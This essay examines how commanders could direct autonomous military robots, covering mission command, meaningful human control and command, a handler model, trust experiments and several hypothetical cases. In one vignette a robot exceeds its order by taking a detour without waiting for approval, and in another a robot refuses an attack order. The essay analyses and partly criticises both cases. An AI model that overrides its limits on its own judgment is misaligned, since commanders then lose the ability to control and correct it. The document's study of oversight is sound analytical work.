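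Disciplined initiative is the duty to act toward the commander's goal when orders no longer fit. The 2026 verdict depends heavily on the qualification "functionally bounded". A robot that picks a new path around a fallen tree, within a time limit, shows initiative in this bounded sense. The harder case is a robot that breaks its limit because the purpose seems to require it, as the one in the vignette does when its radio fails. A captain might praise a sergeant for that, but with a machine the captain would first want to know whether it had judged the situation correctly or had just treated a firm limit as a preference, which the outcome alone would not show.

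The two assessments agree that machines can accept risk, but their reasoning is weakest on this point. Hepworth and colleagues argue that machines are good at quantifying risks and comparing options, but that is estimating risk, not accepting it. Accepting risk means being prepared to answer for the loss, and the US Army manual gives that job to commanders, who accept risk on behalf of subordinates trying to meet the commander's intent. Michael adds that autonomous weapons would change which risks matter. With fewer soldiers in danger, commanders would worry more about escalation and harm to civilians, which are much harder to quantify than the chance of losing a vehicle.

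Hepworth and colleagues left out competence because they assessed only the principles most common across Western militaries, and only two of the six lists they compared, the Australian and the American, include it. The omission is unfortunate because the American manual, as quoted in From the Green Notebook's *The Science and Art of Command* (2022), treats competent commanders, subordinates and teams as "the basis of effective mission command". Competence is also the easiest of the seven principles to test in a machine. Bunker's plain "yes" is too general, though, because a robot that follows a road competently by day may not do so in smoke.

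An ideal sergeant may be too demanding a standard for judging a robot subordinate. Before the 2019 manual appeared, General Stephen Townsend admitted that many in the army found mission command "confusing or insincere", according to Joint Base Langley-Eustis. Some human subordinates never get the freedom that some writers want to give robots.

### One order in full

Suppose an infantry company is about to cross a river, and its captain orders, "Screen the northern flank until the company has crossed." A screen is a line of observers who give early warning. A sergeant and a squad would need little more than that sentence, but three robots that drive and watch by themselves would need much more instruction. The problem hardly arises with remotely driven robots, because their operators would fill in what the order leaves out.

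The first thing to settle is how far out the screen should be. Armchair General, a military history magazine, explains that time and distance are the main considerations in choosing a screen line. Say the company needs 10 minutes to get into cover, and a report takes 2 minutes to reach the captain and be checked. Enemy vehicles move at 0.3 kilometers a minute and can hit the crossing from 2 kilometers away. The robots' cameras can recognize a vehicle at 1 kilometer. The line then has to be at least this far from the crossing:

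2 + (0.3 × 12) − 1 = 4.6 kilometers

A sergeant knows without being told that the enemy can hurt the company before reaching the river. A robot told to warn the company 12 minutes before enemy vehicles reach the river would not account for this, and would set up 2 kilometers too close.

| | What a sergeant would infer | What the captain would have to tell the robots |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Cover every approach from which an enemy could fire on the crossing, and shift if the crossing point moves. | The two ends of the line, any places to avoid, such as a village or a minefield, and a second line in case the crossing moves. Do not go beyond the line without approval. |
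| Time | Stay until the last vehicle and the wounded are across, whatever the timetable says. Ask for new orders if the captain abandons the crossing. | Which signal ends the task, who may send it, what the backup signal is, and what to do if neither arrives by a set hour. |
| Force | Watch and warn. Shoot only if it is necessary to get away. | Keep weapons locked unless a named person approves the shot. Do not fire if the link is down. |
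| Lost communications | Try another radio, then send a runner. Keep watching in the meantime. | How long to keep trying, where to move to regain the link, when to stay and when to withdraw, and which robot takes charge. |
| Reporting | Report whatever would change the captain's plan. Ignore the cows. | Report any armored vehicle, any group of more than five people on foot, and any robot lost or stuck. Send a picture with each report, say how certain the identification is, and check in every 10 minutes. |

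The robots could still choose their positions along the line, decide when to move and divide the ground among themselves. A captain could also give them a rule like the one in Hepworth and colleagues' vignette, where a robot must report any detour that adds more than 5 percent to its travel time.

Some of the difficulty comes from conditions that occur together. If the link fails just as the company finishes crossing, the robots won't receive the signal to leave. A rule to withdraw after 30 minutes of silence might leave the flank open while half the company has yet to cross. A rule to stay might mean losing three robots. The captain would probably choose the second rule, since losing robots is less serious than losing soldiers, and Devitt expects orders to machines to be bolder than orders to people in such cases. But the robots can't protect the company without warning it, so staying makes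 sense only if they can raise the alarm another way, such as by firing a flare. A sergeant would listen for engines on the far bank, send someone to look and probably make the right decision without a rule.

In *How to Train Your AI Soldier Robots*, Hamilton (2020), a scientist at the RAND Corporation, imagines several hundred robots swimming up a river when the enemy spots and attacks them. Someone or something has to decide whether they retreat, and with poor communications it will probably be one of the robots. The others must know whose orders count, so they need a hierarchy. The same applies to three robots on a screening mission. If an enemy shell destroys the middle one, the other two should probably spread out to cover the gap, but not if each leaves its position assuming the other will stay.

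The table somewhat overstates the sergeant's advantage, because the army has also taught the sergeant most of these things over years of training. A unit could write the robots' rules once, test them and reuse them as standing orders, so that the captain would have to add only the line, the signals and the deadline. The robots could then show their planned positions on a map and answer questions about what they would do if the link failed. Soldiers repeat an order back to their commander for much the same reason, to catch a misunderstanding before anyone moves. But standing orders can't give the robots the sergeant's ability to recognize a situation that the rules never covered.

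### Meaningful human control

Meaningful human control is the best-known standard for human authority over autonomous weapons, but it has no agreed definition. Hepworth and colleagues describe it as supervision in which an operator directly oversees what a system does and can intervene. They list four elements that most definitions share. Operators must have the training and information to make good decisions. They must have the ability and the time to change or stop what the system does. The system must be predictable and well tested. Accountability must be clear from the system's design to its retirement.

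This standard works best where the link is reliable and events are slow enough for a person to follow. On the river screen, a soldier watching three video feeds could see that a supposed column of trucks was a line of tractors and stop a false alarm. If the robots were armed, the same soldier could also stop an unlawful or mistaken shot. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants humans to supervise autonomous weapons effectively and be able to intervene and shut them down in time. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people.

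The main weakness is that the supervisor needs time and a link to the machine, and an enemy will try to deny both. An enemy can also jam or attack a constant radio link. Hepworth and colleagues add that close supervision wastes the speed and independence for which armies want autonomous systems. But they go too far when they say that the standard assumes micromanagement, because by their own account control doesn't have to mean remote control and includes testing and accountability. The UN's expert group on autonomous weapons has since moved to a looser phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which Hepworth and colleagues cite from 2025.

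### Meaningful human command

Devitt (2023) introduced the term "meaningful human command" for situations in which nobody can supervise a machine in real time. A cyber defense may act too fast for a person to follow, an undersea drone may do so little for weeks that nobody can keep paying attention, and a swarm may do too much at once. She proposes an "advance control directive", in which a commander would decide beforehand what a machine may do while it is out of contact. The idea comes from the advance care directive in medicine, in which patients state which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves.

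Preparing a signed directive for a machine would take the commander and a team of lawyers, engineers and simulation specialists. They would run likely scenarios, slowing down fast ones and speeding up slow ones to a human pace, and adjust the machine's permissions based on the results. The directive would describe the machine, the conditions and missions the directive covers, the legal rules, and the commander's goals and attitude to risk. It would also specify who is responsible for what, how to operate the machine safely, how to recover it if damaged, and what records it must keep. After the mission, the machine would transfer its records for review.

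The strongest argument for a directive is that someone decides calmly and with good information. If things go wrong, investigators have a document showing what that person authorized. A directive also suits limited tasks, such as Devitt's example of robots searching tunnels for trapped miners.

Devitt acknowledges its main weakness. Much evidence shows that medical directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because illness rarely develops as the patient imagined. She replies that a machine, unlike a patient, can be restricted to tasks that people can plan for. That helps more in tunnels than in battles, where an enemy will try to create the situation that the directive left out. The medical comparison is also morally incomplete, because patients consent to risks to their own bodies, while a commander signs for risks to other people. Devitt says that the signature doesn't make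 the commander morally responsible if the commander gets only partial information.

Hepworth and colleagues adopted Devitt's term in 2026 but changed its meaning. Devitt's commander authorizes particular actions for particular scenarios. In Hepworth's version, the commander states an intent and some limits, and the machine works out the actions and may pass parts of the job to other machines. Hepworth and colleagues call this "human command, AI-supported control". Robots would hold the equivalent of a rank, to show what they are fit to do and where they stand in the flow of information.

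The best argument for this version is that it would still work without radio contact. A robot screening the river could move to a better position without first getting permission if it had been given the purpose of the mission. This version would also fit the way armies already give orders, and could apply to supply trucks and planning software as well as weapons.

The main objection is that calling the relationship "command" may disguise a loss of oversight, since the machine would have the most freedom when nobody could watch it. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that autonomy is most useful in conditions, such as a loss of communications, where AI is also most fragile and no human fail-safe exists. If this is right, machines should be given less authority when the link fails, at least over weapons.

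Hepworth and colleagues would answer that command has always involved checks. Their machines would act only within certified limits, and they say that humans would stay accountable. They also argue that there is no accountability gap, because a chain of human decisions always leads to the use of a weapon. But they place much of the assurance at the level of the whole unit, and the chain may not include anyone who could have prevented the harm. The objection is strongest for armed machines. If an unarmed robot is screening a company, the likely result of a bad decision is a missed warning. That could still be fatal to the company, but the captain can reduce the danger by also posting a few soldiers.

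### Handlers

Wood, at Hamburg University of Technology, proposed in July 2026 that soldiers should treat opaque AI systems roughly as handlers treat military dogs. General Coffman had made a similar remark about working dogs, but Wood turns the idea into a way of assigning people. A handler would work with one system during training, in the field and during later repairs. In training, the handler would try to trick or break the system to learn how it fails. In the field, an officer would assign a task, and the handler would decide whether conditions were right to "take off the leash". The handler would have to stop if using the system would be unlawful or too dangerous to civilians.

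Wood's strongest argument is that handlers get to know their machines. A dog's handler can't know what it is thinking but learns to sense when it is about to misbehave, much as tank commanders notice that something is wrong with their vehicle before they can say what. This sense could be more useful in a fight than an explanation from the software, which takes time to read and may be wrong. On the river screen, a handler might know that these robots mistake cattle for vehicles in mist and tell the captain to put a soldier at the foggy end of the line. The arrangement also makes a named person responsible for each system.

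The comparison with dogs fails in several ways, most of which Wood acknowledges. An error in networked software can affect many machines at once, whereas a dog's mistake affects only that dog. The causes of failure also differ. Dogs go wrong through fear or frenzy, usually in a particular situation, while software fails because of bad data, programming errors or enemy interference, and a single failure may be a symptom of a much wider fault. Learning to read a nervous dog therefore doesn't teach a handler to recognize poisoned training data. Machines are also replaceable, and an army wants soldiers to be willing to lose them, so handlers shouldn't become as attached to them as they do to dogs. Wood suggests pairing the handler with the software and loading it into different vehicles, so that the partner would survive the loss of a vehicle. Finally, handlers and dogs can be sincere with each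 other, while a machine's signs of sincerity might be only programming.

A more basic weakness is that familiarity may make handlers more confident without improving their predictions. Wood notes that people with more technical knowledge sometimes predict pets' behavior better than the owners do. Experiments would be needed to show whether handlers predict a robot's errors better than people relying on a good test report. A software update could also change the robot's behavior overnight and make months of experience misleading. Wood's proposal to give handlers a say in retraining would help only if they also got time to learn the new version.

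To reduce shared errors, Hamilton suggests training robots in different simulated environments so that they don't all respond to a situation in the same way. This would make a unit more robust, but what a handler learned about one robot would apply less well to the next. That would be a drawback for an army that wants each operator to run several robots.

The handler model and the 2026 version of meaningful human command seem to assign responsibility differently. Wood gives it to the handler, while Hepworth and colleagues have the commander delegate directly to the machine. The existing US Army rule suggests a way to combine them. The captain would stay responsible for the screen as a whole, and the handler would answer to the captain for how the robots were used, which is the part of a subordinate's job that a robot cannot do. The handler could also help write the standing orders for lost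 communications and supervise the robots directly when the link was working. The captain would still have a human subordinate, and the robots would be more like the handler's dogs than junior soldiers.

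## Hypothetical cases of refused orders, informing and sacrifice

A captain who works through a handler still needs to know what to do when a robot doesn't carry out an order or exceeds it. Armies have little experience of this because most robots in service do only what an operator makes them do, so writers on the subject have made up cases.

A hypothetical case can show that a rule is missing or that two duties conflict. Suppose a regulation says that robots must obey officers and must never endanger civilians. If an officer orders a robot to attack a house with civilians inside, the robot can't do both, so the regulation must also say which duty comes first. The case shows this even if it never happens. But it can't show how often such conflicts will occur or how much training they deserve. It also assumes facts that are usually the hardest to establish, such as that the robot's sensors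 are right, whereas a real officer would have to decide whether to believe them.

### A robot declines to attack

In *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a report for the US Office of Naval Research, Lin, Abney and Bekey (2008) describe a commander who orders a robot to attack a house known to harbor insurgents. The robot's sensors see through the walls and detect many children inside. It is programmed to follow the rules of engagement (the orders that limit when a force may fire) and to minimize civilian casualties, so it refuses. They ask whether we should defer to the robot, which may know more, or to the officer, whose order is legitimate as far as he or she knows.

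Such a robot would need considerable autonomy, since it would have to interpret the scene and the rules. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed a design for one in 2007. Schneier's *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots* reproduces a summary in which Arkin calls these first steps "very preliminary".

Elsewhere in their report, Lin and colleagues write that a properly programmed robot could disobey only by mistake, never intentionally. This is consistent with their example of a robot that declines to attack, because the robot they imagine can learn better ways of reaching its goals but cannot rewrite the laws of war and rules of engagement in its program. When it declines, it is obeying the people who set those rules. The officer's dispute is therefore with those people, and armies already know how to settle it, because a captain cannot cancel a general's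 rules of engagement.

The harder problem is that the robot may have misapplied the rules. The presence of children does not by itself make an attack unlawful. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, an attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated. Attackers must call it off if this becomes apparent. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts the basic rule. No treaty gives a number for "excessive", though a robot might need one. Lin and colleagues ask, for example, whether a force may kill one high-ranking fighter if five civilians would also die. The robot's sensors can detect children in the house, but whether the attack is unlawful also depends on its military advantage, which the officer may know more about.

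The sensors may also be wrong. Suppose 20 out of 400 targeted houses contain children. A robot that detects children in 95 percent of the houses that have them, and mistakenly reports them in 5 percent of the others, will correctly decline 19 attacks and wrongly decline another 19. Once insurgents learn how it works, they may also put children, or heated dummies, in the houses they want to protect. These are good reasons not to let the robot make the final decision, but they don't justify ignoring it, since half of its warnings in this example would be right.

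US law already expects soldiers to refuse some orders. The Manual for Courts-Martial lets a court infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, so soldiers disobey such orders at their own peril. The inference does not cover a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime. Soldiers who obey an unlawful order cannot use it as a defense if they knew it was unlawful or if a person of ordinary sense would have known. Lin and colleagues worry that letting robots refuse orders might lead soldiers to refuse more often. It might, but mainly because a soldier who has seen the robot's picture of the children can no longer claim not to have known.

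The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not address refusals directly. The 2023 version requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the limits its commander intended must stop or get further input from its operator. A robot that stops and asks for input therefore fits the policy well, while one that nobody could overrule would not.

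Lin and colleagues also ask who would be responsible for what happens after a refusal. In their view a robot is a tool, and an officer answers for their choice of tools unless a programmer or manufacturer caused a fault the officer didn't know about. They admit this may be too simple, for example if a procurement officer accepted inadequate testing.

Command responsibility is a separate legal doctrine. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, which established the International Criminal Court, makes military commanders criminally responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent them or refer them for investigation. The United States is not a party to the statute, but its Supreme Court upheld a similar duty in 1946 in the case of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita. The doctrine applies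 when a subordinate commits a crime, but a robot has no criminal intent, so prosecutors would probably have to charge the officer directly for ordering or recklessly allowing the attack.

The robot's refusal would matter at such a trial because it also warns the officer about the children in the house. Before the refusal, the officer could honestly say that the house seemed to contain only insurgents, but an officer who then calls in artillery on it does so despite the warning.

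A workable rule would have the robot hold its fire, send the officer the image and the rule it applied, and wait. The officer could cancel the attack, look again or override the robot, and the robot would record any override under the officer's name. Lin and colleagues fear that a rogue officer might override a robot's safeguards, and compare this to the same danger with nuclear weapons. Requiring a second officer's agreement would reduce the risk. The rule is hardest to defend when gunmen in the house are shooting at a squad pinned down outside, because delay can also kill people. In that case, one officer's approval would probably have to be enough, with a review afterward.

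### A robot goes beyond its orders

A robot can also depart from an order by doing more than the order allows. In a vignette that Hepworth and colleagues published in April 2026, a loitering munition hits an armored vehicle and leaves a soldier unconscious and in need of surgery. Enemy air defenses rule out a helicopter, so the commander turns to a ground robot of a kind not now in service, which can plan its own route and take spoken orders.

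The robot offers three routes. The fastest crosses open ground, where the enemy could easily see the robot and might then fire on the rest of the unit. The most hidden is steep and slow and could drain the battery. The commander chooses the middle route, which runs under trees, and tells the robot to put concealment ahead of speed. If a change of route would add more than 5 percent to the travel time, the robot must notify the commander and recommend what to do.

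On the way, the robot raises more dust than expected and slows down, which adds 2 to 3 percent. Then it finds a fallen tree across the track. The detour would add 7 percent, so it sends a message, but there is no signal. It takes the detour without waiting. The commander gets the news partway through and approves.

Hepworth and colleagues count this as disciplined initiative, but the order has two flaws. The commander told the robot to notify and recommend but never said whether it had to wait for an answer, so the robot may not have disobeyed. It is also unclear whether the 7 percent includes the earlier delay. If it doesn't, the robot was 9 or 10 percent behind schedule, about twice the limit. A sergeant would probably ask about both points before setting off.

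Approval is also easy because the stakes are low. On a one-hour journey, 5 percent is 3 minutes and 7 percent is a little over 4. It would be much harder to approve a detour that added 40 minutes, or one that took the robot past a second unit and drew fire onto that unit. The commander's approval doesn't show that the robot had the authority to turn when it did.

The order could have settled this by giving two limits instead of one. Above 5 percent, the robot would ask and wait a set time, say two minutes, before using its own judgment. Above 20 percent, or on any route near other troops, it would stop and try to restore the link, even if that endangered the casualty. Many commanders would hesitate to give that last instruction explicitly, but without it the robot would have to make the choice for them.

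### A soldier refuses to advance on a machine's word

Sparrow and Henschke expect software to direct soldiers in combat. Suppose the software sends an instruction to cross a road to a private's headset, and the private stays in a ditch. The Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the US armed forces, determines whether the private has committed an offense.

| Article | What it punishes | Whose order it must be |
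|---|---|---|
| 90 | Willfully disobeying a lawful command | The accused's superior commissioned officer |
| 91 | Willfully disobeying a lawful order | A warrant officer, noncommissioned officer or petty officer |
| 92 | Failing to obey a general order or regulation, or any other lawful order | For the other orders, a member of the armed forces whom the accused has a duty to obey |
| 99 | Misbehavior before the enemy, such as cowardly conduct | No order is necessary |

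Software is not an officer or a member of the armed forces, so nobody is legally bound to obey its own instruction to cross the road, however good its information is. The private may still have violated Article 99 if the real reason for staying in the ditch was cowardice.

The answer changes if the captain decided that the private should cross and the software only delivered the message. According to the Manual for Courts-Martial, neither the form of an order nor the way it is transmitted matters as long as the order is understandable, so a captain's order given through a headset is as binding as one given in person.

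The difficult case is a captain who tries to lend the software a captain's authority by saying in the morning, "Do whatever the system tells you today." The manual requires an order under Article 90 to be a specific mandate to do or not do a specific act, and a general exhortation to do one's duty doesn't count. A defense lawyer would argue that the captain's instruction is equally general. Prosecutors might have a stronger case under Article 92, which covers standing orders and dereliction of duty.

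The law also gives the private a reason to want a human order. Suppose the software suggests firing at a group of people who turn out to be farmers. A soldier who acts on a superior's order has a defense unless the soldier knew the order was unlawful or it was obviously unlawful. If the private acted only on the software's suggestion, the private probably has no order to cite as a defense.

In *Le comportement du fantassin dans le combat robotisé*, a French army paper that is not an official position, Gérard de Boisboissel, a research engineer at the Saint-Cyr officer academy, describes a better arrangement. Many soldiers under fire wait for someone to follow, he writes, and a robot can set the pace. Soldiers follow the robot because their leader has ordered it forward, and the leader chooses its speed based on the threat and how tired the unit is. De Boisboissel adds that soldiers will trust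 a remotely driven robot to protect them if they know that a comrade close to the fighting is driving it, but not if the operator is far from danger. These claims are informed predictions, since they draw on Michel Goya's study of soldiers under fire, which wasn't about robots. Laboratory experiments on obeying robots test some of the same ideas.

A soldier might also refuse because the robot seems dangerous. Lin and colleagues cite a semi-autonomous South African army cannon that malfunctioned in October 2007, killing nine of the army's own soldiers and wounding 14. They ask whether soldiers should at least be told about such risks, but doubt that consent means much when soldiers generally can't refuse an order. They also say soldiers have no general right to be safe from their own side's weapons. An order to advance beside an unreliable robot isn't unlawful just because it may be foolish.

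The simplest rule is that every message should show whether it is an order, who gave it and when. A soldier or squad leader could decide whether to follow "Suggested: cross now", but would have to obey "Captain's order, 14:05: cross now". If the captain approved 40 messages a minute without reading them, soldiers would be legally bound by orders that nobody had considered, so an army that adopts the rule should also limit how many orders one officer can approve.

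### A robot records its own squad

Recording needs no autonomy. Even a remotely driven robot normally sends video to its operator, and an army only has to keep the footage.

In *Governing Lethal Behavior*, the 2007 report containing the robot design, Arkin argued that a robot working alongside soldiers could independently and objectively monitor everyone's conduct and report violations, and that its presence alone might reduce them. Such a monitor could be useful because soldiers may not report one another. In a 2006 US Army mental health survey in Iraq, only 55 percent of soldiers and 40 percent of marines said they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant.

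Lin and colleagues accept that soldiers can take loyalty too far and cover up each other's crimes. But they worry that a robot that records and reports everything could damage the squad's trust in each other as well as in the robot. Soldiers who know they are on camera may become too cautious. For example, a soldier may see a comrade push a man to the ground without knowing that the man was reaching for a grenade. The soldier would probably help at once if there were no camera, but may hang back if the footage might later look like an assault.

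Neither side offers evidence of how soldiers behave around a recording robot. De Boisboissel's French paper gives the worry only limited support. It says that robots contribute nothing to group spirit and may weaken it because soldiers may come to see robot operators as a separate kind of fighter, which has little to do with cameras. The paper therefore recommends that operators train and socialize with the rest of the unit.

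That advice makes Arkin's proposal harder to carry out. The operator of a remotely driven robot sees its footage first, and the closer the operator is to the squad, the stronger the pressure to delete it. The robot would be an independent witness only if the footage also went to someone outside the unit. Software that looked for misconduct on its own would avoid this problem but would also produce false accusations, which would damage trust the most.

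The Pentagon's directive on its law of war program already requires service members to report possible violations, so soldiers have no legitimate interest in hiding them, but they do have one in keeping officers from watching every joke and mistake. The robot could record continuously but seal the footage, which would preserve evidence of violations and protect the soldiers' privacy. An investigator outside the squad's chain of command would open the footage if someone was killed or wounded, if anyone made a complaint, or if a soldier asked for it in his or her defense. Otherwise the army would delete it after a fixed period.

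Under command responsibility, a commander who has the footage may be unable to claim later that they could not have known about a killing. This gives honest commanders a reason to watch the footage, but it also gives dishonest ones a reason to switch the camera off before a raid. The rule should therefore also require an investigation when a recording is missing, unless the robot was damaged.

### The leader is killed

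Suppose a platoon leader dies during an attack. The most senior surviving soldier is a corporal behind a wall who can see only one street. The platoon's robots can drive and watch on their own, and together they can see the whole village.

Under US Army Regulation 600-20, only members of the armed forces who hold rank can exercise command, and if a commander dies, the senior soldier regularly assigned to the unit takes over. The corporal therefore commands the platoon, including its robots. One could argue that the software should take over at least until the corporal catches up, because it has the most information about the battle, but the regulation doesn't allow this.

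The regulation makes it clear who is in command, but the corporal may be unable to control the robots if they accept instructions only from the dead lieutenant's tablet. The robots also may not be able to tell a dead lieutenant from one whose radio has failed. If the corporal takes over and the lieutenant then reappears, the robots could receive different orders from each. Robots that work as a team may also have their own hierarchy, and Lin and colleagues warn that such complexity creates more chances for errors. Errors could arise, for example, if the robots' hierarchy doesn't match the human one.

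The corporal may also be unable to use the information the robots collect. De Boisboissel, following Goya, writes that a soldier in intense combat can keep track of about seven things at most. The soldier's weapon, orders and comrades take up most of that attention, so the soldier can't steer a robot and may forget it is there. De Boisboissel thinks leaders could still consult software about their tactical options, based on the terrain and remaining ammunition, as long as it doesn't overload them and slow them down. A message that the enemy is leaving by the north road, with two possible responses, might help the corporal a great deal, while twelve video feeds would be useless.

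The corporal takes on legal responsibility with command, but only to a fair extent. The Rome Statute's test of effective control would protect someone who inherited command of six robots in name only and had no working way to direct them.

Under Directive 3000.09, it would be hard to justify a design in which armed robots started choosing new targets because their commander was dead.

International talks have not produced a specific rule. On October 29, 2026, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer had just proposed negotiating a treaty, with a draft ready by 2028. But the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the forum for these talks, decide by consensus. In November, opposition from powers including the United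 States and Russia blocked a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty (Jurist, 2026, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*). A group of government experts will instead draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterward whether it should be binding. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed to a clear and immediate mandate.

The talks concern only autonomous weapons, so a binding instrument could settle what the platoon's armed robots may do after the lieutenant's death, and perhaps how much authority a person must keep over the robot outside the insurgents' house. It would probably not cover whether software may tell a private to cross a road.

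In the corporal's case, the army could load the platoon's order of succession into the robots before the attack. If the leader were silent for a set time, the robots would offer control to the next person on the list and tell everyone else. Until someone accepted, they would lock their weapons but could keep watching, relaying messages and carrying out unarmed tasks from the last order. Locking the weapons might get people killed if the platoon were relying on the robots' fire then. An army that found this unacceptable could let the robots keep firing, for a few minutes at most, at targets the lieutenant had already approved.

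### Soldiers and robots need the same resources

Even simple robots can compete for resources. De Boisboissel predicts that future operations will include an early fight for the radio spectrum, because robots, vehicles and infantry can't communicate without it. Soldiers and robots on the same side also have to share the spectrum they win.

Suppose a platoon's network carries 10 megabits a second. Four robots each need 3 megabits for video, and the soldiers need 1 for voice and location data, for a total of 13. Serving the soldiers first leaves enough for three robots. A robot that drives itself can manage with an occasional short message, so it should usually lose its video before a remotely driven one does. The exception is an armed robot with a person on the loop, which should lock its weapon before it loses the connection.

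Transport is a harder case because putting soldiers before robots isn't always right. Suppose one vehicle can either take a wounded soldier to a surgeon or fetch batteries for the robots guarding 20 others. The batteries matter only because they help protect those 20 people, but that could be reason enough to fetch them first. In the vignette by Hepworth and colleagues, the commander makes a similar choice by rejecting the fastest route, partly to protect the rest of the unit. The robot supplies the options and estimates, and a person decides whose risk to increase.

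By the same reasoning, if a squad and a stuck robot both need covering fire, the squad should normally get it, even if the robot was expensive. In 2008, Lin and colleagues put the price of a military robot at between $100,000 and several million dollars. They point out that an enemy could capture a robot intact more easily than a tank and then reprogram it. That is a reason not to leave the robot in working order, but destroying it from a distance may be safer than recovering it.

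Robots can also slow a unit down. De Boisboissel reports that in demonstrations with ground robots, soldiers often ended up moving at the robot's pace without intending to. They kept turning around to see whether the robot was following, and at every stream or wood they had to make sure it could get through. Units also waited for the robot to be in position before starting each new phase. A squad that has to cross a street while the enemy is reloading could miss its chance by waiting 30 seconds for a robot.

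The French paper proposes a robot support group slightly behind the front and close to the commander. Its operators would be under less stress than soldiers in contact with the enemy, and the commander could divide the robots and their radio links among the squads. Soldiers at the front could take control of a nearby robot on request. But two squads may ask for the same robot at once, so the commander would have to rank them before the attack and say who may change the ranking if the plan fails.

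The ranking should also cover retreat. De Boisboissel expects soldiers in a disorderly withdrawal to rely on the robots to protect them, and perhaps to stop protecting themselves. That could be disastrous if the robots' bandwidth or batteries had already gone to someone else. Before the attack, the commander would need to decide which robots will stay behind to cover the soldiers and reserve enough power and radio capacity for them, even if the squads could use it sooner.

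## Laboratory experiments on reliance, obedience and loyalty

Psychologists have tested milder versions of the choice facing a private told over a headset to cross a road under fire. In their experiments, people accept or reject a machine's advice, work under a robot that tells them to carry on when they want to stop, or join a team that includes robots. Most participants were students, and all were safe. The machines were often less autonomous than they seemed. Some were software agents that proposed plans in a simulated mission, some were scripted robots, and others had a hidden operator.

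### What makes people trust a robot

Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011), in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, pooled the early research. They found 29 studies from 1996 to 2010, and could use correlations from 10 papers and experimental comparisons from 11. They expressed the comparisons as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. By convention, a d of 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one, and a correlation (r) of 0.25 is medium and 0.4 large.

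| Possible influence on trust | Correlation (r) | Experimental effect (d) |
|---|---|---|
| All influences together | 0.26 | 0.71 |
| The robot | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| The robot's performance | 0.34 | 0.71 |
| The robot's other attributes, such as its looks or personality | 0.03 | 0.47 |
| The environment, including the team and the task | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| The person | 0.09 | −0.02 |

The robot's performance, including how often it fails or raises a false alarm, had the strongest link with trust. This is encouraging, because people should trust a reliable robot more. But a correlation of 0.34 accounts for only about 12 percent of the variation in trust, and the experimental figure for performance comes from just two studies. The figure for the person also comes from two studies, one of which found no effect and the other a large negative one, so it doesn't show that a soldier's training or temperament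 is irrelevant. A later update of the analysis, *Evolving Trust in Robots*, found significant influences in all three groups, including the person.

Nearly all the early studies measured trust once, with a questionnaire, after people had interacted with the robot. Hancock and colleagues warn that people who report trusting a robot don't always act that way. Behavior can reveal much more than a questionnaire. The US Army sent an armed robot called SWORDS to Iraq in 2007, but soldiers never used it in the field because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly and they didn't trust it to be safe. The meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues also left out studies of software that only gives advice, so its findings on trust apply better to an armed robot than to an assistant on a headset.

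*A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, by McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues, examines the risks people take when they trust a robot. The results suggest that researchers who want to build trust should improve robots' performance in situations where users are unsure how reliable the robot will be. For a squad, these situations might include the first week with a new robot or the first night using it in smoke.

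### Telling good advice from bad

Raising trust is useful only if soldiers can still recognize when a machine is wrong. Suppose a machine identifies vehicles correctly 90 percent of the time. A soldier does so 75 percent of the time, whether or not the machine is right. The soldier can accept the machine's answer, or reject it and work out an answer alone, which may match the machine's.

| What the soldier rejects | Share of all advice rejected | Correct decisions |
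|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 90% |
| 60% of the machine's errors and 10% of its correct answers | 15% | 92.25% |
| 15% of both | 15% | 87.75% |
| 30% of both | 30% | 85.5% |
| Everything | 100% | 75% |

The second and third soldiers in the table reject the same amount of advice, and a questionnaire might show that they trust the machine equally. But one does better than the machine alone and the other does worse. The general formula is

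share correct = 0.90 + 0.075 × E − 0.225 × C

where E is the share of the machine's errors that the soldier rejects, and C is the share of its correct answers that the soldier rejects. The machine is wrong 10 percent of the time, and the soldier would get 75 percent of those cases right, which gives the 0.075. It is right 90 percent of the time, and the soldier would get 25 percent of those cases wrong, which gives the 0.225. Rejecting advice therefore pays only if the soldier is more than three times as likely to reject an error as a correct answer. A soldier who can't do that should accept everything.

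It is optimistic to assume that the soldier's errors are independent of the machine's, because fog that blurs the camera's picture also blurs the soldier's view. Suppose the soldier is still right 75 percent of the time overall, but only half the time when the machine is wrong. If the soldier rejects 60 percent of the machine's errors and 10 percent of its correct answers, the two together are right 91 percent of the time. To improve on the machine alone, the soldier has to be more than four times as likely to reject an error as a correct answer.

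### Machines that explain their reasoning

Showing soldiers how a machine reached its answer can help them catch its errors. Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), in *Humans and Autonomy*, describe the US Army Research Laboratory's work on this, which uses a three-level model called situation-awareness-based agent transparency. At the first level, the machine displays what it is doing and plans to do. The second adds its reasons, and the third adds its predictions, which can include how uncertain they are. A robot screening a river might display "moving to the second line", then "fog is blocking the camera", then "arrival in four minutes, with a one in five chance of losing the link".

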